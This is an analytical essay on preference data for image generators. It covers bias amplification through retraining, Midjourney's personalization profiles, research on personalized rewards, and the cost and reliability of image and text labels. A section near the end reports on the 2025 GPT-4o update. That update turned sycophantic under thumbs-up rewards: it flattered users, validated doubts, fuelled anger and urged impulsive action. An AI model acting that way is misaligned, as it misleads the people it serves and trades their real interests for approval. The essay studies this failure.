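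Bias in how a model depicts people can grow in the same way as a preference for sunshine. Suppose a fifth of the gardeners a model draws are old, and users choose the younger of two gardeners 55 per cent of the time. After ten rounds of curated retraining with grids of four, only about 5 per cent of gardeners would be old. This could happen even if users didn't care about age. If the model drew young faces more cleanly, users who always picked the cleanest face would also make old gardeners rarer, just as a reward for confidence changed the mix of classes in CIFAR-10.

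The output also depends on who does the picking. Ferbach and colleagues note that the makers of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, an early set of image ratings, warned that their raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. They suspect that JourneyDB has a similar bias. According to their theorem, such a bias matters more in repeated training than in a single round, because a taste only slightly more common among the raters than among the public can eventually determine the whole output.

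### Keeping the output varied

A KL penalty limits how far preference training can move a model, but only if the comparison model stays the same. Suppose a company trains five versions in a row with β at 1, each time penalizing distance from the previous version. The effects multiply, so the fifth version is the same as one trained once from the original model with β at 0.2. In the garden example, the share of sunny gardens rises from 20 to 98 per cent. If the company had always penalized distance from the original model, the share would have reached 43 per cent in the first round and stayed there.

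A company can't keep its first model as the standard forever, since that model may be unable to write legible words or draw hands. The natural choice is each new version before any preference training. Whether tastes then accumulate depends on that version's training data. If the data include many images that users picked from earlier versions, the old preferences are already built in, and the penalty helps preserve them. Holz's 2022 remark suggests that Midjourney has trained on such images at least once, but the company hasn't published how many go into each version.

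Developers can also reward variety directly by adding a term that is larger when the images for a prompt differ more. The KL penalty already contains one. For a model π and an original π₀, the negative of the KL divergence equals

entropy of π + average of log π₀(x), with x drawn from π

and entropy is a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. A separate diversity term lets the developer ask for more spread without tying the model more closely to the original. The difficulty is deciding which differences count. If the term compares colours, training can satisfy it with four identical gardens under four different skies.

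This variety is useful to an image service because a user needs only one good image from a grid. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split in tastes, a model that draws sunny gardens 90 per cent of the time produces no overcast garden in 66 per cent of four-image grids. If it draws sunny gardens 70 per cent of the time, that falls to 24 per cent. Personalization addresses the same problem by giving different users different images.

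## Shared taste and individual taste

When a user picks a watercolour of a community garden over a photograph, a developer can use the choice in three ways. It helps train a model that pleases the average user when combined with everyone else's choices. It is also evidence of what this user likes, which a service can use to tailor images to her. Finally, it shows that the grid of generated images held at least one worth keeping, which matters to anyone who judges a model by the best image in a batch.

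These aims can diverge widely. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer photographs, 40 per cent prefer watercolours, and everyone picks their preferred style when shown one of each. The original model produces each style half the time. Photographs win 60 per cent of the pooled votes, which gives them a reward advantage of about 0.4. With the KL penalty and β at 0.1, training on that reward makes 98 per cent of the images photographs. Users who prefer watercolours then get one in about 59 images, down from one in two.

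| Model | Images in the viewer's preferred style (%) | Grids of four with at least one such image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, half A and half B | 50 | 94 |
| Trained hard on pooled votes | 60 | 63 |
| Adapted to each user | 100 | 100 |

After pooled training, the average image suits its viewer more often, as intended. But the service has become much worse for users who need only one good image per grid. The votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. They would be the same if the majority only slightly preferred photographs and the minority couldn't use them at all.

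gwern argues that developers should aim for the best image in a batch. Training for high average ratings worked while models were poor, in his view, but now produces "the junk food of media". He wants a model whose best image out of 100 beats all others, and doesn't care whether its typical image wins most random comparisons. He expects this to be harder to train, because the maximum of a batch does not give a straightforward gradient. Policy-gradient methods could get round that by scoring each batch by its best image, though they would then have to work out which of the 100 images deserved the credit. Somebody also has to find the best image. If a reward model trained on pooled votes does the searching, it will hand the watercolour lover a photograph.

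### Midjourney's personalization profiles

Midjourney accounts for individual taste with a personalization profile, a stored record of one user's taste that the company applies to that user's prompts. Midjourney released a test version in June 2024. Until then, the model had filled in the many details that prompts leave open according to the community's combined preferences, as The Decoder reported in *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. With a profile, the model fills them in according to the user's own preferences. Midjourney built the first profiles from users' votes between pairs of images and their likes on the site's Explore page, and required at least 200 votes or likes.

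A user switches the profile on by adding --p to a prompt. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page from the time of version 6, Midjourney then attaches a short code for the profile, and anyone who knows the code can use that person's taste instead of their own. The same page explains that the --stylize setting, which runs from 0 to 1000 and defaults to 100, controls how strongly the profile affects the image.

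Holz said before the launch that explicit instructions would take priority, so a prompt for a watercolour should produce one regardless of the user's profile. He also said that 95 per cent of participants in internal tests found the personalized version significantly better than the standard model. This seems to be the only test result Midjourney has offered. The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year*, which reported the figure, does not mention how many people took part or whether they knew which images were personalized. People who have just spent an hour teaching a system their taste may be inclined to see that taste in the results.

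Midjourney rebuilt the feature at the end of 2024. According to its *Profiles and Moodboards*, users could start with 40 ratings, and a profile should be "fairly stable" by 200. Going up to 2,000 ratings would still improve it, but nobody should need 10,000 any more. Users could also keep several profiles and set defaults for different projects, as The Decoder described in *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support*. This suits the designer with the open-day poster, because her choices for a client may differ from her choices for her own wall, and a single profile would average the two.

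Forty votes between pairs of images provide at most 40 bits of information, far too few to learn a person's taste from scratch. Midjourney probably learns how tastes tend to differ from the votes of all its users, then uses a new user's votes to estimate where that person's taste fits. Midjourney has not published its method, so this is a guess, but the research described below works this way.

With version 7 in April 2025, Midjourney turned personalization on by default and required users to rank at least 200 pairs of images before they could try the model, according to Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model*. Every tester therefore supplied at least 200 votes, which the company could also have used to train the general model. Version 7 profiles were supposed to carry over to version 8 in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation*.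 In July 2026, Midjourney announced in *Version 8.2* that personalization would "understand" users' taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, and that new profiles would draw on a larger and improved pool of images. The company published no measurements with either claim. Since then, it has made profiles work with its image-editing model and let users preview a prompt in the style of a profile, according to changelogs relayed by Releasebot.

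### 5,445 ratings

gwern tested the feature in 2024, before the rebuilding, by rating 5,445 pairs in about a week. His profile made a visible difference and helped him avoid the "Midjourney look", but he felt he gained very little after about 400 ratings. He blamed the choice of pairs.

One user who rated images for Midjourney reported that the service seemed to pair them at random, so that the two differed in every respect. For example, a photograph of an Instagram swimsuit model appeared next to a painting in the geometric De Stijl style. A vote for the painting might mean that he disliked swimsuits, photographs, Instagram or some flaw in the photograph. He would have preferred pairs that differed only in their aesthetics. Many images were also malformed, and some appeared repeatedly.

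He also complained that most votes were predictable. Swimsuit pictures kept appearing long after he had made his dislike clear, and he thought a preference model should by then have been able to predict more than 95 per cent of the comparisons easily. If a model predicts an answer with 95 per cent confidence, and that confidence is justified, the answer provides less than 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely. He guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons could teach the system more than the 1,500 or more it was then using.

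After many ratings in a long session, he also had to force himself not to choose the glossier image. If other people tire in the same way, their later votes will move their profiles towards the average taste that personalization is meant to avoid.

A user called flipvertical, who had ranked about 2,000 images, replied with a more favourable report. They had skipped perhaps 30 per cent of the images and considered most of the rest "crap" that they would never want to generate. Yet the resulting profile captured some of their key tastes, including a sense of narrative detail, and they found this mysterious. Gwern recommends the feature too. His summary in *Midjourney Personalization Flaws* calls it inefficient, noisy and crude, but still useful.

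The large number of random pairs may explain flipvertical's experience. One vote can't separate a user's reasons, but over hundreds of random pairs, the warmer picture will sometimes be more realistic and sometimes less, so a statistical fit can separate a preference for warmth from a preference for realism. Images the user would never want can be as useful for this as attractive ones. gwern's objection to random pairs is therefore strongest for a user's first few dozen votes, while his objection to predictable pairs gets stronger with every vote.

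Neither user made a blind comparison, though profile codes would make one easy. A friend could run the same prompts with the user's code and with a stranger's, then ask the user which images they prefer.

### Choosing which pairs to show

gwern's remedy is active learning, in which the model chooses the questions that will teach it most. A simple version would show the user only pairs on which the model expects an even vote. That can go wrong, because a vote may be hard to predict simply because the user doesn't care. A better measure is

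information gained = uncertainty about the vote − average uncertainty that would remain if the user's taste were known

with both terms in bits. Suppose the service believes a new user is equally likely to be a watercolour lover or a photograph lover, and that each type picks its own style nine times out of ten. For a watercolour against a photograph, the vote is even, so the first term is one bit. If the service knew the user's type, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the vote is worth 0.53 bits. For two equally good watercolours the vote is also even, but it would stay even whichever type the user was, so it teaches the service nothing about her type.

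By this measure, pairs in very different styles, like those in Midjourney's last rating rounds, are useful for starting a profile, while pairs like those gwern wanted would be more useful for refining it later.

Selecting images from a pool the service has already scored costs little. Making new pairs that differ only in style would cost more, though even in 2023 the 100 images needed for 50 pairs would have cost less than two dollars. Many users would probably pay that to avoid making a thousand ratings.

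Picking each pair to improve one user's profile mainly hurts the general model, because the service rarely gets many people's votes on the same pair, or votes on a new model's failures.

Active selection can also distort the pooled result. Suppose that of 100 users, 50 always choose style A, 30 always choose B and 20 choose at random. If everyone votes equally often, A wins 60 per cent of the votes. But if the service selects pairs only by how unpredictable the user's choice is, it collects three votes from each decided user and 20 from each undecided one, whose choices never become predictable. A then wins only 350 of 640 votes, or 55 per cent, and its apparent advantage in reward falls by more than half. Giving each user equal weight would correct this case. A more general safeguard is to keep a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs, although this wastes some of each user's time.

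gwern suspected that Midjourney was putting its own ranking tasks ahead of his profile. The repeated images and the dozens of attention checks he passed fit that suspicion, since both help a company measure the reliability of its raters. They would also fit a system that nobody had yet optimized.

### How much knowing the user adds to prediction

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, give the most favourable estimate. A vision-language model tagged 50,000 images from Pick-a-Pic with some 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. The researchers compressed these tags into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any image on each of them. The reward of an image x for user u is then

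r_u(x) = (G + b_u) · s(x)

where s(x) is the list of 50 scores, G holds the weights that all users share, and b_u holds the user's own departures from them. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the user's votes gives b_u. A penalty keeps the departures small unless the votes support them, so a user with very few votes gets nearly the shared reward.

The test used 50 held-back comparisons from each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. A model with one set of weights for everybody correctly predicted 69.5 per cent of these choices, about the same as PickScore's accuracy on its own test. Personal weights raised this to 77.1 per cent. When the researchers split users into four groups by how many training comparisons they had supplied, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in every group, including the one with only 11 to 20 comparisons per user.

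Some of this gain may come from memorizing particular images rather than learning users' tastes. In Pick-a-Pic, the winning image appeared again in the next round, so if the researchers split each user's comparisons at random, the same image could win in both the training and test data. Personal weights can fit such an image much more easily than shared weights can. Testing each user's weights only on prompts left out of that user's training data would avoid the problem.

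Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, found a smaller benefit with data collected for the purpose. They generated 5,077 images with two recent models, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and collected about 70,000 ratings from about 200 people. Fifteen people rated each image on a slider from bad to excellent, so researchers can see directly where tastes differ, which they mostly cannot do with Pick-a-Pic's data.

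The model takes the image, its prompt, the rater's demographic details and a learned record of the rater's taste. For a new user, it needs ratings of 15 images, which it uses to find the five most similar people in the training data and combine their records. It was right 66.3 per cent of the time when predicting which of two images a new user had rated higher, compared with 64.3 per cent for HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for everyone. Some of this two-point gap may not come from personalization, because HPSv3 was not trained on these ratings.

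Maerten and colleagues also tested pairs on which users disagreed, where a shared score can do no better than chance.

| Test | What the model knew about the user | Shared reward (%) | Personal reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic users, Bai and colleagues | At least 11 comparisons | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| New users, Maerten and colleagues | 15 ratings and demographic details | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| The same, disputed pairs only | 15 ratings and demographic details | 50 | 55.2 |
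| Users in the training data, disputed pairs only | Usually hundreds of ratings | 50 | 61.4 |

The model thus learned something about individual taste, but it got nearly four in ten disputed pairs wrong, even for people whose ratings it had trained on. Near-ties explain part of the error. A user rarely puts the slider in the same place twice, so a small difference between the ratings of two images she likes equally still counts as a preference. Leaving out pairs with similar ratings raised accuracy across all remaining pairs to nearly 80 per cent.

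A gain of a few points in overall accuracy can matter a great deal to a minority of users. Suppose users broadly agree on four-fifths of pairs, where any good model predicts their choices correctly 75 per cent of the time. On the remaining fifth, they split 60–40 by firm personal taste. The best possible shared model would score 72 per cent overall, and the best possible personal model 80 per cent. The eight-point difference would come entirely from the disputed fifth, where the shared model would wrongly predict the choices of the same 40 per cent of users every time.

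### Making images for one user

Better prediction of a user's taste helps that user only if the image generator can use the prediction. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes PASTA, a Google system that learns a user's taste during a single session. The user writes a short prompt, and a language model expands it in four ways. The user sees a column of four images for each expansion, but not the expanded prompts, and picks the column with the best image. The system uses that choice to propose four new expansions, and the process runs for five turns.

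About 100 paid raters produced more than 7,000 such sessions. The researchers used them, along with public data including Pick-a-Pic, to train a simulated user, which then generated over 30,000 more. The simulator assumes that people fall into a limited number of types. Training alternates between estimating which type each user probably belongs to and refitting each type's preferences. Its predictions improved as the researchers added types, up to about 16, and matched roughly 70 per cent of the raters' choices. Telling 16 equally common types apart takes four bits, and a choice among four columns gives at most two bits, so a few turns could in principle identify a user's type.

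PASTA is meant to balance showing users what they seem to want against learning more about them. A language model suggests 25 prompt expansions in five categories, a second network estimates how much each would contribute to the user's final satisfaction, and the system shows the best four, with at most one from any category. But it values a set of four as the average of their separate values, which doesn't account for how the four differ from one another. How much the system can learn from a choice depends on those differences, so much of the variety has to come from the category rule.

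Raters compared the final images with those from the same language model without this training, and Nabati and colleagues report an 85 per cent relative improvement. If that figure refers to how often raters preferred each system, they chose the trained one about 65 per cent of the time and the untrained one about 35 per cent. Training on the simulated sessions alone made the system slightly worse than the untrained one, and training on both simulated and real sessions gave the best result. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from learning individual tastes, because a system that had only learned to write better prompts for everyone would also have won.

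*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relied much more on simulation. The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50,153 different aesthetic profiles, each with about 50 liked and disliked attributes, and had it judge nearly a million generated images in those roles. A second model learned to predict whether a given user would like a given image, and its internal representation of the user then guided an image generator. That representation could be used to pick out the right person among 300 about 20 times as often as chance, so a taste profile can also work as an identifier.

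Simulated users' tastes fit a list of attributes by design, but real users' tastes may not, so Mo and colleagues also tested their system on 100 sets of preferences from 38 real Pick-a-Pic users. It scored 76.8 on their measure of fit to the user's taste, against 69.4 for the best rival. However, the measure came from the same model that had guided the generator, which gave their system an advantage. In a separate study, 15 design experts preferred the system's images to each rival's more than 63 per cent of the time, but they were judging which image suited someone else's history.

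Bai and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and adjust its starting noise, over 30 steps, to raise the user's personal reward. Their images won 63.0 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary output of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons using a description of each user's taste, which it had written from ten of that user's choices. Whether the users themselves would agree with its judgements is unknown. A far simpler method, adding a written taste profile to the prompt, won 55.7 per cent. Scores for general quality, such as PickScore, hardly changed, which suggests that Bai and colleagues' method adapted to particular users rather than just making prettier pictures.

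Maerten and colleagues tested personalized images with the users themselves. For each of six people from their training data, a language model repeatedly rewrote 18 prompts and kept the versions whose images scored highest on that person's predicted taste. Participants then compared images in 7,650 pairings without knowing how the images had been made.

| Image | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Optimized for the participant's own taste | 1065 |
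| Optimized for another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Not optimized | 1016 |
| Optimized for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized for Q-Align, another shared reward | 922 |

The scores use the Elo scale from chess. The 49-point gap between the first and third rows means that the higher-scoring images would win about 57 per cent of the time. Images optimized for someone else still had nearly half of that lead. The images made for the participant's own taste would beat them about 54 per cent of the time.

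## Cost and quality compared with preference data for text

Most people can choose between two pictures in a few seconds, but to choose between two written answers, they have to read both and sometimes check them. This difference makes preference labels much cheaper for images than for text, and it also affects which faults the labels can reveal.

### The judge's time

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, describe how their employer, Rapidata, collected over two million votes on pairs of images from four generators, including Midjourney. A session of up to three choices took 12.5 seconds on average, so a single choice took at least four seconds. When raters also had to read the prompt, two choices took about 15 seconds. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that raters took about 10 seconds to judge how well a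 caption fits a picture, and spent much of that time reading the caption.

Annotators take about a minute to compare two chatbot answers, and far more time when the answers are longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators took an average of 56 to 57 seconds per pair on Helpful and Harmless, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately difficult questions, a simple choice between two long answers took 419 seconds.

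Suppose every judge earns $15 an hour. A 5-second choice between images then costs about 2 cents, and a 60-second comparison of texts costs 25 cents. The table applies the same wage to the measured times.

| Task | Seconds | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two images | 4 to 12 | 2 to 5 cents |
| Choose between two short chatbot answers | 57 | 24 cents |
| Choose between two sets of eight images | 106 | 44 cents |
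| Choose between two long answers | 419 | $1.75 |

The third row comes from *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), whose raters chose the set of pictures they would rather show colleagues for a presentation. The researchers paid about 50 cents per judgement, so image labels are cheap only when the question is simple.

Text annotators spend most of their time reading, so a developer can ask them for more feedback at little extra cost. In the study of long answers, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked needed 9 per cent more time. A language model rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite and its original formed a new pair. One sitting produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one, at about 44 seconds per pair. However, people had directly compared only the first pair.

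### Pay, training and checks

Prices vary even more than times, mainly because of who the judges are. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports paying crowd workers one cent for each comparison of two answers. To earn $15 an hour at that rate, a worker would have to judge a pair every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast to read both answers. At the other extreme, the experts in *JudgmentBench* (2026) spent 242 hours on about 3,070 judgements of written work. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, or nearly $16 per judgement, because they counted some of it at $1,000 an hour. About half of these judgements were checklist scores, not comparisons.

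For images, *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) treats 5 cents as a fair price per comparison. At that price, the 959,000 preferences in the second version of Pick-a-Pic would have cost $47,950, but its users supplied them without pay. Some researchers pay much more. In *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), annotators earned $30 an hour and three of them labelled each item.

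Training and checking add to the cost for both images and text. For ImageReward, candidate annotators had to study the written guide and take a test, and Xu and colleagues didn't hire those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers'. Inspectors later sent invalid annotations to someone else for relabelling. Rapidata relies on automatic checks instead. It mixes in questions with an obvious answer and makes anyone who responds too quickly wait five seconds.

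Judging text often requires specialists as well. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew on over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. At least three people compared each pair, and each wrote a short reason for their choice. An average task had two answers of about 1,700 characters each, after 2,600 characters of earlier conversation. That is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. At $15 an hour, reading alone would cost $3 per pair for three annotators, and specialists usually earn more.

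A developer also pays for judgements it cannot use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements for reasons such as failed attention checks.

### Making something to compare

Images now cost very little to generate. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* puts the cost of generating 232,000 images at $186, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Even when a developer generates images only for people to compare, their time costs far more than the images.

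When a subscriber upscales an image, Midjourney avoids both costs, because she wanted the grid anyway. It only has to store her choice and prepare the data for training.

A chat service normally gives one answer, so a comparison requires a second one that the user didn't request. The service pays to generate it, and the user is interrupted by having to read it. At the length of the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, that adds about 280 words, or more than a minute of reading. OpenAI does look at users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons when it tests a new model on a small group, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Chat services can also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without generating a second answer, but such a rating doesn't compare two answers to the same question.

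Images are also easy to judge in the middle of another activity, such as a game, when few people would read two long text answers. For *GameLabel-10K* (2024), 188 players of a mobile game supplied nearly 10,000 image labels in three weeks. The researchers estimated the cost at about $8, based on the revenue the game usually earned from ads that players watch for a reward.

### How often judges agree

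Cheap labels are a bargain only if they are good enough. Researchers often measure their quality by how often two people who judge the same pair make the same choice. They also report kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree.

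InstructGPT and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data established the practice of training assistants on comparisons, but Wang and colleagues consider the Anthropic data low in quality by later standards, partly because its answers came from relatively weak models. When He and colleagues had new annotators judge a sample of it in 2026, an annotator's answer differed from the majority's on 20 per cent of the harmlessness items and 23 per cent of the helpfulness items. These annotators could also choose "neutral", which gave them more ways to disagree.

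Several newer studies allow a closer comparison. For images, three annotators compared 400 pairs in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), and three people judged each of 160 pairs in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026). For text, the table includes long research reports from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), responses of AI agents handling private information from *PrivacyAlign* (2026), and emotional conversations from *AttuneBench* (2026).

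| What people compared | Agreement between two judges (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageReward annotators | 65 | not given |
| Images, ImageReward researchers | 71 | not given |
| Images, 160 pairs | about 82 | 0.69 |
| Images, 400 pairs | 84, without ties | 0.49, with ties |
| Research reports | 71 | 0.43 |
| Responses of AI agents | 78 | 0.61 |
| Emotional conversations | 58 | −0.02 to 0.23 |

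The 82 per cent figure is calculated from the published counts, in which all three judges agreed on 73.8 per cent of pairs and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest.

The ranges overlap, so these figures don't show whether people agree more about text or about images. They also depend heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. *Human Preference Score v2* reports lower agreement on images when the two generators are close in quality. If all judges follow the Luce choice rule with the same rewards, the same two judges will agree 61 per cent of the time on images whose rewards differ by 1, and 79 per cent of the time when the difference is 2. Images in one Midjourney grid come from a single model, so agreement on them would probably be near the low end.

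Agreement scores also depend on how disagreements are treated. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.89, far above anything in the table, but its developers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and removed the pair if even those differed widely. They also used a form of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The judges in *BiVLC* (2024), who could choose one of four images or reject them all, had a mean kappa of 0.49, but they were looking for the image that matched a description, not the one they liked best.

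Judges don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but some disagreement between people probably comes from this inconsistency rather than from different tastes.

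### What people can see at a glance

Two people judging text can also agree and both be wrong. A person comparing two pictures of a garden knows which one she finds more beautiful, and nobody can correct her. But if she prefers a chatbot's confident explanation of a medicine, she may not know that the dose is wrong. Faulty code can look tidy, and flattery is most effective when people don't recognise it. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators could search the internet to check claims, but this takes time that users who click a thumbs-up usually haven't spent.

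Sometimes annotators can't see the evidence they need. PrivacyAlign's annotators saw two responses from AI agents, but not the long record of what the agents had done, and had to say whether each response left out something it should have included. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.12 for these omissions, compared with 0.56 for leaks of private information. Much of this gap arises because omissions were rare, which makes chance agreement high, but missing information is also harder to notice than information on the page.

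Pictures also have faults that people miss when they choose quickly. A user who asks for seven gardeners has to count them to notice that there are only six. A sign may be misspelled in letters too small to read in the grid. Some generators often get anatomy wrong, and ImageReward's annotators marked problems with bodies in about 21 per cent of images. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that people can easily judge anatomy when a researcher asks about it. But a user who is choosing the image with the best light may not look at the hands.

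Rapidata's rankings of image generators changed with the question raters were asked. Raters judged images by overall preference, by how few odd or impossible things they contained, and by how well they matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 ranked last of four for overall preference but second for avoiding oddities, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 ranked second for preference and last for avoiding oddities. Raters had the same few seconds for both questions, but they apparently gave oddities little weight when asked only which image they preferred. However, the scores were close together, and corrupted prompts spoiled about 1.5 per cent of the comparisons.

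A careful viewer can usually spot an image's faults, such as an extra finger or a misspelled sign, from the image alone, but spotting a false claim in a text often requires outside knowledge. The difference is smaller for images meant to inform. Someone who wants a diagram of a heart may choose an attractive one with the vessels in the wrong places.

### Whether volume makes up for noise

A service with millions of picks can tolerate many random errors. Let p be the chance that a label is right, and count each right label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. After n labels, the expected total is n(2p − 1), while its random scatter is roughly √n. The total stands out from the scatter to the same degree whenever n(2p − 1)² is the same, so the number of labels needed grows as

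1 / (2p − 1)²

Labels that are right 75 per cent of the time give a value of 4, and those right 60 per cent of the time give 25, so 6.25 times as many of the noisier labels are needed. This assumes that the variance is the same for both. Accounting for the difference would raise the ratio to 8.

At the illustrative prices, 6.25 image choices cost about 13 cents, half as much as one text comparison. Noisy upscales can also add up to a lot of evidence. If the roughly 42,000 upscales in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data are right 60 per cent of the time, they provide about as much evidence as 6,700 votes that are right 75 per cent of the time. But those votes would cost only about $140 at 2 cents each, so free picks save little money unless a company wants millions of labels, or labels from the people who wrote the prompts.

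The same rule can turn the agreement figures into numbers of labels. Suppose each pair has a better item, and two judges each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so (2p − 1)² equals twice that probability minus one. ImageReward's 65 per cent agreement then implies that each label is right 78 per cent of the time, and the 71 per cent for research reports implies 83 per cent. A developer would need only about 1.4 times as many ImageReward labels as research-report labels, a small difference compared with the difference in price. The assumption that each pair has a better item suits questions with a right answer better than questions of taste, where judges may genuinely disagree.

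Developers can also reduce noise by having several people judge each pair, but this is often a poor use of money. If each judge is right 75 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 84 per cent of the time. By the same formula, that majority is worth about 1.9 single labels but costs as much as three. Because new image pairs cost little to make, a developer learns more by showing each judge a different pair, unless the aim is to check the judges or measure disagreement.

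None of this helps with systematic bias, which pushes many labels in the same direction. Suppose all viewers would prefer the correctly spelled version of a poster to a misspelled one if they read both closely, but so many miss the mistake that only 45 per cent choose the correct version. A majority of 101 such votes picks the correct version about 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so more votes only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, if one user in ten picks images for their empty sky, those picks will make up about the same share of a larger sample.

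### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is an example of this problem in text. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In its fuller account, OpenAI explained that it trains such models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The ratings were probably one cause among several, but OpenAI's assessment was early, and the company didn't measure how much each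 change contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signs from users. The user trials were a weak check because they partly relied on the same kind of approval as the training, so a larger trial would probably have made the wrong decision look safer. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

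Image services face a similar risk, since picks also reflect first impressions. A company that trains on picks and then tests the new model by counting picks could miss a drift towards glossy pictures. To catch this, it would need a different test, such as asking designers to review the output or asking users a month later which pictures they still like.

The parallel is limited, though. An assistant that agrees with a user's bad plan can mislead her about the world, and she may never find out. An overly glossy picture of a garden doesn't mislead her about gardening, because she can see what she is getting. Much image generation is also meant to please the user, whereas people ask an assistant for answers that may be unwelcome. The GPT-4o case is therefore most relevant where an image has to be accurate as well as attractive. Another difference is that a pick from a grid compares images for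 the same prompt, so it isn't distorted by some users giving a thumbs-up more readily than others.

### Labels from AI judges

Machine labels are now much cheaper than both kinds of human label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost 8.3 cents and one from GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents. Those labels classified comments rather than comparing pairs, but the gap is similar for images. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* reports labelling the images for 58,000 prompts with five reward models for less than $20. Such reward models were usually trained on earlier human choices, so much of this saving comes from reusing existing human labels.

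Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, instead used a general model, GPT-4 Vision, to score images on four qualities, which gave 1.2 million preferences. A reward model trained on them scored 66.3 per cent on ImageReward's own test, slightly above ImageReward's 65.1, but its 67.1 per cent on Pick-a-Pic's test was a few points below PickScore. Chance could explain that gap, but it fits the earlier evidence that models learn different things from annotators and users, and suggests that AI labels can replace annotators' labels more easily than users' choices.

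AI judges agree with people on questions of taste about as often as people agree with one another. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), an AI reviewer matched human preferences on about 70 per cent of image pairs, excluding ties. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges also agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time on text. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of conversations with people who have dementia, AI labels matched the majority of three human judges on 81 per cent of pairs. A majority is easier to match than one person because some individual errors cancel out.

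AI judges do better on specific questions about an image. They agreed with people on about 85 per cent of nearly 6,000 yes-or-no checks in *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which covers images made from several reference pictures. On questions about details in *GenOlympiad* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 68 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 91 per cent when it first had to locate the relevant part of the image. Such checks could catch the wrong counts and misspelled signs that users overlook.

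However, AI judges can make the same mistakes, and then adding more judges does not help. The three judges of text agreed with one another about 80 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with people. All three favoured whichever answer came second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60 per cent of the time, while people chose it half the time. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes the same problem for images. When one vision-language model picked the best images from a batch, another that served as judge passed many of the wrong ones. A second judge from a different family of models made the same errors, though to a lesser extent. High agreement among AI judges, such as the 96 per cent or more in *GenOlympiad*, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

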